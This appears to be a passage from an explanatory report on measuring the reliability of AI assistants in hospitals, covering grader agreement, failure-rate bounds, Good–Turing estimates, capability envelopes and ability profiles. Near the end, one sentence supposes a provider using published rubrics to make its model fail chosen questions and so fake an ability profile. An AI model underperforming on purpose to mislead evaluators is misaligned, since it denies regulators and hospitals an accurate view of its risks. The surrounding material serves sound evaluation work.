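Bedi and colleagues had clinicians grade responses to 56 of the same test items and compared their grades with the models'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with clinicians was 0.47, and clinicians' agreement with one another averaged 0.43. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models can stand in for clinicians, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on the note-writing benchmark the models agreed with clinicians less (0.31)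 than clinicians agreed with one another (0.46). The three grading models were also among the nine being tested. Finally, clinicians' low agreement with one another means that they have no common standard for a grader to match.

Evaluators can check a summary without a reference answer by comparing each statement with its source. Shah and colleagues used software to find the passages in the patient's record closest in meaning to each part of the summary. A language model then judged whether those passages supported the facts stated. The method works on records that no evaluator has read. But it can't detect omissions, such as a summary leaving out the patient's warfarin, because it checks only what the summary states.

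Answer keys can also be wrong. Bedi and colleagues found that the reference answers in one benchmark occasionally included details from the patient's record that the models had never received. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics and automatically checked only their final answers. If the human solution contained an error, such a test would mark a correct answer wrong. When a system is about as good as the people who write the key, a mismatch shows only that one of them has made a mistake, and an expert has to redo the problem to find out which.

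A correct final answer may also rest on bad reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 39 models and 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best models exceeded 95% accuracy, but models sometimes reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. A grader who looks only at answers counts these as successes. A user, such as a doctor, who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer might be misled.

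People who evaluate robots increasingly ask a model to watch a recording and decide whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts have made contact, no model exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success, so a robot's automatic score may be too high.

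### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose that evaluators run *n* independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

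The bound assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer misses 40% of them, the bound rises to 5/n. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but cases of the same kind are not. If the assistant confuses the prescribed dose with the dose the nurses gave, it will make the same mistake in record after record.

Statisticians describe this with a within-kind correlation, ρ. It is 0 if cases of one kind are no more alike than cases of different kinds, and 1 if all cases of a kind succeed or fail together. With *m* cases per kind, the *design effect* is

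1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information.

In an invented example, a test covers 100 kinds of task with 30 cases each, and the correlation between cases of the same kind is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 3,000 cases give about as much information as 309 independent ones. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would give.

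A separate limit is that the evaluators tried only 100 kinds of task, so the assistant could still fail outright on up to about 3% of all kinds. Adding patient records would not reduce this figure without more kinds of task. The table shows different ways to divide the same 3,000 cases, again assuming an invented correlation of 0.3 and no failures.

| Kinds | Cases per kind | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound on share of kinds that fail outright |
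|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 90.7 | 33 | 26% |
| 100 | 30 | 9.7 | 309 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1,875 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Evaluators seldom test so few cases of each kind of task, because adding another patient's record takes little work, while adding another kind of task requires a new success criterion and perhaps a different specialist to write it. Very small samples also miss occasional failures. If the assistant fails at some kind of task one time in five, three cases of that task will all pass about half the time, but 30 almost never will.

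By this calculation, even 35 benchmarks are a small sample. If Bedi and colleagues had drawn theirs at random, each covering one kind of task, a model that passed them all might still fail at up to about 8% of all kinds of task.

### Estimating the unseen share

Users will also make requests of kinds that no list contains. The logs give some indication of how often this will happen. If many kinds of request have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet.

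The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, makes this exact. Let pₖ be the probability that a request is of kind *k*, and suppose the log holds *N* requests. Kind *k* is missing from the log with probability (1 − pₖ)ᴺ, so the expected unseen share is

Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ

Kind *k* appears exactly once with probability N pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once. Dividing by *N* leaves

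Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹

For a long log the two sums are almost equal, so the unseen share is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of requests logged. The same estimate comes from removing each request in turn and finding the share whose kind appears nowhere else in the log, since each of those requests would have been new to someone who had read all the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has logged 10,000 requests and 600 kinds appear only once. The unseen share is 6%. Suppose also that evaluators have tested every kind in the log and shown that the assistant fails at most 1% of the time on them. In the worst case it fails on every unseen kind, and the overall failure rate is

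0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 100% ≈ 6.9%

If the evaluators cut the failure rate on tested kinds of task to 0.1%, the upper bound would fall only to 6.1%. The true rate is probably much lower if results carry over from tested tasks to new ones.

The estimate also depends heavily on how evaluators group requests into kinds. If they put every request under "answer a question about the record", no request is new, so the unseen share is zero, although they have learned nothing about the assistant. Nearly every request is new if they treat each wording as its own kind. A reasonable rule is to split a kind whenever its cases need different standards of success.

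Automatic sorting doesn't reliably follow that rule. The instructions that Shah and colleagues gave their model include an example that turns a question about whether any of a patient's drugs causes dry mouth into "Check for drug interactions". A single drug can cause dry mouth, so answering that question correctly requires something different from an interaction check. Clinicians who reviewed 100 queries agreed with the assigned medical task 73.5% of the time on average. The clustering method also places every query in some cluster, however odd the query is, which can hide the requests whose count the Good–Turing estimate depends on.

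### How users change the profile

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but a new tool changes what people ask for. Before ChatEHR, Stanford staff used a chat tool that had no access to patient records, so they had to paste in text themselves. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Unell, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) covers 25,173 interactions with that earlier tool from December 2023 to May 2024. The most common task was writing for professional communication, at 23.9%. Once ChatEHR loaded the record automatically, summaries and record review made up about 58% of queries. The two analyses sorted tasks differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but evaluators who had relied on the older logs would probably have put too much weight on professional writing.

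Developers can ask future users what they want. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, held workshops with physicians before building a hospital chatbot, and found that most wanted easier access to information. Such answers give a first guess at the profile, which a staged release can improve. Stanford opened its chat window to 15 people, then to about 150, and finally to about 7,000. Before the full release, it used a month of pilot logs to measure errors in summaries.

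The profile keeps changing after that. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, surveyed Mayo Clinic staff during a two-month trial of ChatGPT. At the start, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned using it for clinical reasoning, compared with 5 of 17 at the end, when documentation and summaries had become the most common use. This could be chance, since the samples were small and the anonymous surveys couldn't track individuals. Souaid and colleagues suggest that clinicians try the tool on many tasks and then settle on those where it is quick, helpful and less risky.

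If that is right, requests that the system handles badly will gradually disappear from the logs. A hospital that replaced the model with a better one might see those requests return, but a test set drawn from recent logs would contain few of them. New users also change the mix. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026, up from 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the first three months. An operational profile therefore needs a date, and evaluators have to remeasure it periodically.

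### Rare and severe failures

Even a perfect profile is a poor guide to what to test if some errors do far more harm than others. A simple measure of expected harm per request is

Σₖ wₖ · pₖ · hₖ

where wₖ is the share of requests of kind *k*, pₖ is the failure rate on that kind, and hₖ is the harm that a failure does. Suppose letters make up 50% of requests and go wrong 2% of the time, with a harm of 1. Questions about anticoagulants make up 0.2% and go wrong 5% of the time, with a harm of 1,000. With these invented numbers, the letters contribute 0.01 and the anticoagulant questions 0.1. A kind of request that is 250 times rarer does ten times as much harm.

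A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain only about six of the anticoagulant questions. If the assistant got all six right, its failure rate on them could still be as high as 39%. Evaluators can instead oversample these questions. If the assistant answered 600 of them without a failure, the upper bound would fall to 0.5%. Evaluators then give this group its true weight of 0.2% so that the extra cases don't distort the overall failure rate.

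The harm values are much harder to settle than the weights, because there is no agreed way to compare the harm of a clumsy letter with that of a haemorrhage. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by having a model use a five-step scale, from no harm to death, to rate the worst harm each summary could do. Evaluators can then report severe errors separately instead of hiding them in an average.

Oversampling works only for dangers that someone has thought of and that have enough cases to test. Bielick and colleagues concede that a single hospital may never see enough patients with a rare condition to test a system on them. They suggest that similar hospitals pool their data, or that they use AI only for common conditions. That restriction is hard to apply to an assistant that helps with diagnosis, because the doctor may not yet know that the patient's condition is rare.

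For very low failure rates, even pooling is not enough. In aircraft software, for example, the target can be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered running several independently written programs together, so that a mistake in one could be corrected by the others. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the programs failed independently, but confirming that they do would take just as much testing.

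Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers know only that a system has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Good design practice and experience with similar products can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this confidence still falls far short of what the most demanding targets require.

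A hospital would probably accept a less extreme target, such as fewer than one dangerous error per million requests. To show that the assistant meets it, evaluators would need about three million independent requests without such an error. That is 20 times the number of sessions that ChatEHR had handled by July 2026, and someone would have to check every answer. The model would also have to stay the same during the test. Shah and colleagues rerun each automation's test set whenever a provider updates or retires the model behind it, because the old results are for a system that the hospital no longer uses.

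## Stating the limits of what the system can do

A developer who can't list the tasks in advance can try to describe them instead. A *capability envelope* is a claim of the form "for any task with these properties, the system succeeds with probability at least *p*". If d(x) stands for the measured properties of a task *x*, and *E* for the range of properties that the claim covers, it reads

P(success on x) ≥ p for every x with d(x) in E

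The task can be new, as long as someone can measure its properties and check that they fall inside *E*. Engineers have long made claims like this about aircraft, and more recently about automated cars.

### Envelopes in the air and on the road

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and load factors at which it can fly safely. The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. That turn raises the stalling speed by about 41%, because stalling speed grows with the square root of the load factor. The strength of the structure also limits the envelope, and US rules require an airliner to withstand a load factor of at least 2.5.

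Test pilots start in the middle of an aircraft's envelope of speed, altitude and load and move outward in small steps. They don't have to fly every combination, because they can use aerodynamic theory to predict what will happen between the points they have tested. An airline pilot on a new route can then stay inside the envelope by watching the instruments.

An automated vehicle has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its developer designed it to drive. These can include road type, speed, weather and time of day. When Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the car could drive itself only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic, by day, at up to 60 km/h. Some of these conditions are harder to measure than an aircraft's speed. A car has to detect roadworks from camera images, for instance, and may miss them.

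Language tasks are harder still, because the properties that matter are not physical quantities. Software can count the words in a doctor's request or the drugs in a patient's record. But the request's difficulty also depends on how much medical knowledge it requires, how many steps of reasoning it needs and how well hidden the relevant entry is, and no instrument measures these. Evaluators also have no theory like aerodynamics to predict how a model will behave on a task that falls between two they have tested.

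### Rating the demands of a question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses written rubrics in place of instruments. Each rubric defines a scale for one demand that a question can make, from 0 for no demand to 5+. Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as attention, comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete, which make it harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth number is how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

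The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level *l*. Nearly everyone can answer one at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the rubrics, with three example questions for each level, and had it rate 16,108 test items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. This produced 289,944 ratings. GPT-4o rated one medical question 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning.

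To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items on each scale. Three people rated each item, and they settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. Agreement was lowest, at 0.75, for applied science, the scale that matters most to a hospital.

The items differ from real requests because Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, so that software could grade the results. They also removed questions that GPT-4o rated as highly ambiguous or subjective, and those on which two grading models disagreed. This filtering makes the measurements cleaner, but it might have removed a doctor's ambiguous request for "doses".

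### From test results to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the items. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% correctly. For each model and each scale, they calculated the success rate at every demand level and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here *d* is the demand level, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's *ability*, the level at which it succeeds half the time. (The researchers actually calculate ability as the area under the curve, which comes to nearly the same number.)

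Most items make several demands at once, so a model might fail a chemistry question because its arithmetic is weak. Very few items make only one demand, so as a compromise, the success rate at level 3 of a scale uses only items rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. For the natural science scale, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 items. On these items, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3.

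The ability of 4.3 is more stable than an average score. Llama's average accuracy on the 3,785 items was 62%. If an evaluator repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, even though the model had not changed. The success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would the ability score.

The 18 abilities make up the model's *ability profile*. The profiles showed that larger models mainly had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. The last result is based on only about 300 items.

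### Predicting success on a new item

The simplest way to use a model's profile is to compare it with the demands of a new task. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is only 2.

Zhou and colleagues got better predictions from an *assessor*, a separate program that estimates the chance that a particular model will succeed on a particular item. Their assessor is a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. It learns from each item's 19 numbers and whether the model got that item right, then uses only the 19 numbers to make a prediction for a new item. Training an assessor takes four seconds on a laptop processor.

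Two measures show how good such predictions are. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the assessor separates successes from failures. It is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

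Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual success rates. Evaluators sort the predictions into ten groups, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and compare the average prediction in each group with the actual success rate. If the assessor gives 1,000 items a probability of about 90% and the model succeeds on 870, the gap for that group is about 0.03. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

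An assessor needs to be well calibrated and to distinguish easy items from hard ones. If it predicted the model's average accuracy for every item, it would have no calibration error on familiar items, but its predictions would be the same for easy and hard items.

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessor on three kinds of held-back data: random items, whole tasks and whole benchmarks. In the first test, it had seen other items from the same tasks. In the second, it might have learned from a benchmark's chemistry questions but not its physics questions. They compared the assessor with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text. The table gives AUROC first and calibration error second, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

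| Held back | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did, though its training took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand ratings did clearly better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word summary was no better than guessing. That advantage is good evidence that the scales capture something general about difficulty.

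An unforeseen request is probably more like an item from a withheld benchmark than one from a withheld task, because its format and source are new too. The averages also don't show how much AUROC drops for the most capable models. For o1, it fell from 0.85 on random items to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of o1's drop to a shortage of very hard items, which left the assessor with few failures to learn from. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so an assessor for a current model would have even fewer failures to learn from unless someone added harder items.

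### From even odds to a safety claim

An ability of 4 means that the model fails half the time at level 4, so nobody should read it as a safe limit. To find a safe limit, one has to move down the curve until the success rate is high enough. Rearranging the formula gives the highest demand level at which the success rate is at least *p*:

d = a − ln(p / (1 − p)) / k

A model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 2 succeeds at least 99% of the time only on tasks with a demand level of 4 − 4.6/2, or 1.7, or lower. On the knowledge scales, this means it succeeds half the time at undergraduate level but 99% of the time only at about elementary-school level. The table shows the same calculation for other slopes and success rates at the same ability.

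| Required success rate | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 99% | never | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | never | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The slope matters as much as the ability. With a slope of 1, the model is only 98% reliable even at zero demand, so it has no 99% envelope. With a slope of 2, a developer who wants 99% reliability at level 4 needs a model with ability 6.3. This may be achievable, since some models in the 2025 test already had abilities above 5 on some scales.

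The data are also weakest at low difficulty levels, which matter most for a safety claim. Zhou and colleagues wanted benchmarks that could distinguish strong models, so they left out any on which models of GPT-4's level scored 75% or more, which left few easy items. Llama's natural science curve has no items at level 1, so its value there is an extrapolation. The fit also includes an artificial point at level 20, where the researchers assume that success is zero, and this point carries half of the total weight. That is reasonable for estimating where a curve crosses 50%, but it could shift the estimate of where the curve crosses 99%.

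The calibration results can't fill this gap. An average error of 0.04 on withheld benchmarks is four times the failure rate that a 99% claim allows. Because the top group runs from 90% to 100%, the measure also doesn't show whether items with a predicted success rate of 99% do better than items with 91%. To support a 99% envelope, a developer would need a separate test on items inside the proposed limits. By the 3/n rule, that test would need at least 300 independent items, even if none of them failed. Zhou and colleagues mention "safety operating areas" as a possible use of their method, but they did not derive one.

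### Finer abilities and written descriptions

Eighteen scales may be too coarse, because a model could be good at algebra and poor at geometry, and both count as formal science. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematical ability into 35 parts, such as polynomials, probability and diagnosing errors. Language models marked which parts each question needs, but not at what level, and experts checked their work.

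Zhang and colleagues then estimated the abilities of 41 models from their answers. For each ability a question needs, the method subtracts the question's difficulty from the model's ability and multiplies the result by the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability of success. A new question's difficulty is unknown, so the method gives every new question the same difficulty. Its predictions for a given model therefore depend only on which abilities each question needs.

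Zhang and colleagues estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, with an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.81 (the abstract gives 0.77 to 0.86). This is slightly better than the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues reported for withheld benchmarks, but the test was easier because all three benchmarks contain only mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also built ability lists for physics, chemistry and computer science, with AUROC between 0.77 and 0.79, but they tested each subject within a single benchmark. None of the results shows that abilities measured in one subject predict success in another.

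Dividing abilities more finely also leaves fewer questions for each one. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three mathematical benchmarks, and two, constructing a procedure and carrying one out, had no questions in any of them. For a hospital assistant, a list fine enough to separate anticoagulants from antibiotics might include hundreds of abilities, each needing its own test questions.

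Another approach is to have a language model forecast a score from a written description of the task, without using an ability model. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They wrote a description of each test, leaving out its name and scores, and had several models predict the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

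Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 were off by about 15 points on average. Always predicting the overall average score would have been off by 21 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and by 23 on results from 2025. Memory of published results probably doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage, because GPT-5 was off by a similar amount on 79 results that Park and colleagues collected as soon as the papers appeared. Seven doctoral students who made 20 forecasts each were off by nearly 20 points.

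Given two subsets of the same test, GPT-5 usually predicted correctly which would be harder, but it was worse at predicting exact scores. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy and found that the forecasting model had often underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps, or had treated general ability as carrying over equally well to every task.

A forecast like this can't establish an envelope. If a developer predicts 95% and the typical error is 15 points, the true figure could easily be 80%. The forecasts are also averages over a whole benchmark, whereas a doctor needs to know about one request. But a developer with a list of 849 kinds of request, like the one from Stanford's logs, could use forecasts to decide which kinds to test first.

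### Demands that the scales leave out

An envelope protects users only against the difficulties its scales measure. An aircraft can be at a safe speed, altitude and load and still crash because of ice on its wings, which is why pilots have separate limits for icing. The 18 scales were designed for text and leave out navigation, images and physical action, so they could not yet describe an envelope for a robot. They also measure only what a model can do. Zhou and colleagues say safety-sensitive uses may need further scales for a model's tendencies, such as risk-taking.

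Some demands on the hospital assistant are hard to place on any of the scales. One hospital's record system might list the heparin that keeps a drip line open next to full treatment doses, and a model could know a lot of medicine and still misread that list. The assistant also has to notice that the new antibiotic is missing from the record. The scale for recognising the limits of one's knowledge may cover part of this.

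A test's name is a poor guide to which abilities matter for it. For each of ten abilities, *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) disabled the roughly 1% of certain internal weights that mattered most for that ability, then measured how far a small Llama model's scores fell. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems depended most on recalling knowledge and on understanding how things in the text relate to each other, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. A developer who stated the system's limits on arithmetic problems in terms of quantitative reasoning alone would have left out the abilities that mattered more.

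Zhou and colleagues reply that anyone can add scales, and that predictions will show whether the existing ones are enough. If an important demand is missing, the assessor should do worse on new benchmarks, and it did. They attribute this mainly to the 20 benchmarks containing few of the possible combinations of demands. With better coverage, they expect predictions to become as good on new tasks as on familiar ones. Researchers could test this hypothesis by adding items with new combinations. If predictions on withheld benchmarks didn't improve, a missing scale would be the more likely cause.

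No set of items can cover every combination of levels, because eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion, though most may never occur. The existing items are also highly repetitive. When Zhou and colleagues removed most of those that closely resembled others, the remaining 6,179 gave nearly the same ability profiles as the full 16,108. Adding a few thousand items with unusual combinations would probably help more than adding many more with familiar ones.

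### Weak spots inside the envelope

The definition of an envelope refers to "any task", but the curves describe averages, so a system with an average success rate of 99% inside the envelope can still often get a particular kind of task wrong.

An envelope saves so much testing because evaluators assume that a system which copes with hard tasks will also cope with easier ones. If so, they can test just the hardest combination of levels that the envelope permits, and 300 independent tasks there without a failure would limit the failure rate everywhere inside the envelope to about 1%. Without the assumption, they would have to test every combination. An envelope with five scales, each with levels 0 to 3, has 1,024 combinations, which would need 307,200 tests.

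Language models are known to break this assumption. Zhou and colleagues point out that they may solve very hard university mathematics problems yet make mistakes in basic arithmetic. The methods can also hide such lapses. The logistic curve can only fall as demand rises, so it can't show a dip at an easy level. Zhang and colleagues similarly constrain their neural network to predict more success whenever an ability is higher. But when Kim and colleagues disabled an ability that a test didn't need, the model's score sometimes went up.

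Some apparent lapses occur because a task has many steps, even though each step is easy. If the assistant reads each dose correctly 99.5% of the time and a record contains 40 doses, it gets the whole list right only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The scale for how long a task takes is meant to capture this effect, so an envelope should limit a task's length as well as its difficulty.

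Developers can also remove known weak spots from the envelope. Some propeller aircraft have a band of engine speeds within the normal range that pilots must avoid because of vibration. A developer could similarly exclude a type of request after testing showed that the system handled it poorly. Evaluators still have to find the other weak spots by sampling tasks throughout the envelope and reporting the results for each kind of task separately.

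### Errors in rating a request

A pilot can read the airspeed from a dial, but a person or an automated rater has to judge how demanding a request is, and an error in that judgment can hide a much higher chance of failure. For a system with an ability of 4 and a slope of 2, a request rated at level 1.7 has a 1% chance of failure if the rating is correct. If the rating is one level too low, the request is really at level 2.7 and the chance is 7%. If it is two levels too low, the chance is 35%.

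Errors of one level are probably common, because the agreement of 0.75 for applied science corresponds to a typical difference of about one level between GPT-4o and the human consensus on the six-level scale. Most of the human raters were computing and psychology researchers, and they reported that some questions were beyond their expertise. Clinicians might have rated the medical questions differently.

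The rater also needs to see everything that makes the task hard. "Check for interactions" may be easy for a patient on two drugs and difficult for one on fifteen. A rating based on the request alone would miss this difference, so the rater also has to read the patient's record. Any mistakes it makes in reading the record then affect the rating.

The assessor already allows for some of these errors because it was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, mistakes included. Its probabilities therefore reflect how often the model succeeds when GPT-4o gives a certain rating. This works only while the rater makes similar mistakes on users' requests, which are often vaguer than benchmark questions. A more cautious developer could rate each request several times, use the highest rating, and set the limit a full level below the one read from the curve. In the example, that would leave only requests at level 0.7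 or below. Whether runtime checks can apply such limits to live requests without refusing too many is a separate question.

### When the model changes

An ability profile describes one version of one model. If a provider replaces the model, the old profile no longer applies. Even a new model that is better on average may be worse on a scale that matters to the hospital. Each assessor must also be retrained, because it learns from the results of a single model.

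A hospital can repeat the measurements on a new model without having GPT-4o rate the items again, because the ratings don't depend on the model being tested. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running a new model on all the items takes from a few hours of graphics-processor time for a small model to thousands of hours for a large one, and about a third of that with the reduced set. A hospital that already reruns its tests after each update, as Stanford does for its automations, could include these measurements. But it would have to know that the model had changed, and it might not if another company runs the model.

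The scales will also be too coarse for very capable models, because level 5+ currently covers everything from a hard graduate question to a problem that no human has solved. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10+, which would leave the existing ratings unchanged. However, if the rubrics and items are published, a dishonest provider could use them to choose which questions its model should fail, and so produce a believable false profile. Regulators who relied on these profiles would need test items that providers had never seen.

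The profile also describes the model alone, because Zhou and colleagues ran most of the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. The hospital assistant has both a system prompt and software that finds the relevant parts of a patient's record. If that software fails to retrieve the page that lists warfarin, the assistant may miss the interaction however capable the model is. The hospital therefore needs to measure the profile of the complete assistant, and repeat the measurement when any part changes.

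## How well tested performance predicts performance on new tasks

Predictions based on ability profiles became less accurate on questions from an unfamiliar benchmark. Other researchers have measured *cross-task transfer* more directly, by testing a system on some tasks and checking how well the results predict its performance on others.

### Different questions about the same data

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital assistant how likely a patient is to return to hospital within 30 days. The record doesn't contain the answer, and two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 316 such questions "zero-shot", which means that the models saw no examples with answers.

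Ren and colleagues used 31 public data tables on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. Each table has a main outcome to predict, such as whether a diabetic patient returned to hospital within 30 days. The researchers converted up to 1,000 rows of each table to text and had the models estimate the probability of the outcome for each row. They then removed the main outcome, hid other columns one at a time, and had the models predict each hidden column from the rest. This added 285 tasks to the original 31.

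On the 31 main outcomes, GPT-4o mini had a median AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.72. But many of the data sets contained some tasks on which it scored above 0.9 and others on which it scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Differences between data sets accounted for only 19% of the variation in its scores, and differences between tasks within the same data set accounted for the other 81%. For a small Llama model, differences between data sets accounted for 13%.

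These shares limit what an evaluator can learn by testing. Let ρ be the share of variation that lies between data sets, and suppose that an evaluator tests *m* randomly chosen tasks from one data set. If each score is the sum of a part common to the data set and an independent part for the task, the average of the *m* scores explains this share of the variation in the score on a new task:

R² = mρ² / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

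| Tasks tested | Share explained if ρ = 0.19 | Share explained if ρ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 28% |
| 10 | 13% | 49% |
| No limit | 19% | 53% |

GPT-4o mini's figure is 0.19, so even unlimited testing on one data set would leave 81% of the variation unexplained. Ren and colleagues similarly found that a model's average score on the hidden columns poorly predicted its score on the main outcome.

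The table's second column of results adjusts for how predictable each outcome is. Some outcomes are nearly random, so a low score on them doesn't mean that the model lacks skill. Ren and colleagues therefore divided each model's AUC by that of XGBoost, a standard prediction method, which they trained on rows with known answers. The share of variation between data sets then rose to 53% for GPT-4o mini and 48% for Llama, so the models did come closer to what was achievable in some subjects than in others. For safety, though, the lower share from the unadjusted AUC usually matters more, because a doctor acts on the prediction itself, and a wrong prediction is no better for the patient if XGBoost would also have got it wrong.

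All four models are old, and Ren and colleagues tested them with a fixed prompt and without having them write out their reasoning. Predicting an arbitrary column is also an odder task than most doctors would set. But the hospital would be making a similar inference if it tested the assistant on several questions about diabetic patients and then trusted it with a new question.

### Signals that need no correct answers

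A hospital that wants to try a new kind of request may have thousands of old records but no correct answers to compare with the output. Ren and colleagues looked for warning signs that an evaluator could calculate from the model's predictions alone.

The best was the spread of the predictions, measured by their standard deviation. If the assistant gives almost every patient a 30% chance of returning to hospital, it has probably found nothing in the records that separates those who return from those who don't. On the 31 main outcomes, spread explained about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC and 27% of the variation in Llama's. Across all the tasks, GPT-4o mini had an average AUC of 0.72. On those where the standard deviation was at least 0.4, its average was 0.84. (The largest possible standard deviation for probabilities is 0.5, so these are tasks where most predictions were close to 0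 or 1.)

Widely spread predictions can still be wrong, and the pattern had clear exceptions. Ren and colleagues recommend the measure for choosing which tasks to develop further, but they still want tests with known answers before anyone uses a model for something important.

Giving each model a description of the task and asking it to predict its own AUC or rate its confidence worked less well. For the three weaker models, the answers had little or no relation to actual performance. GPT-4o's answers had some relation to its performance, but they were less informative than the spread of its predictions.

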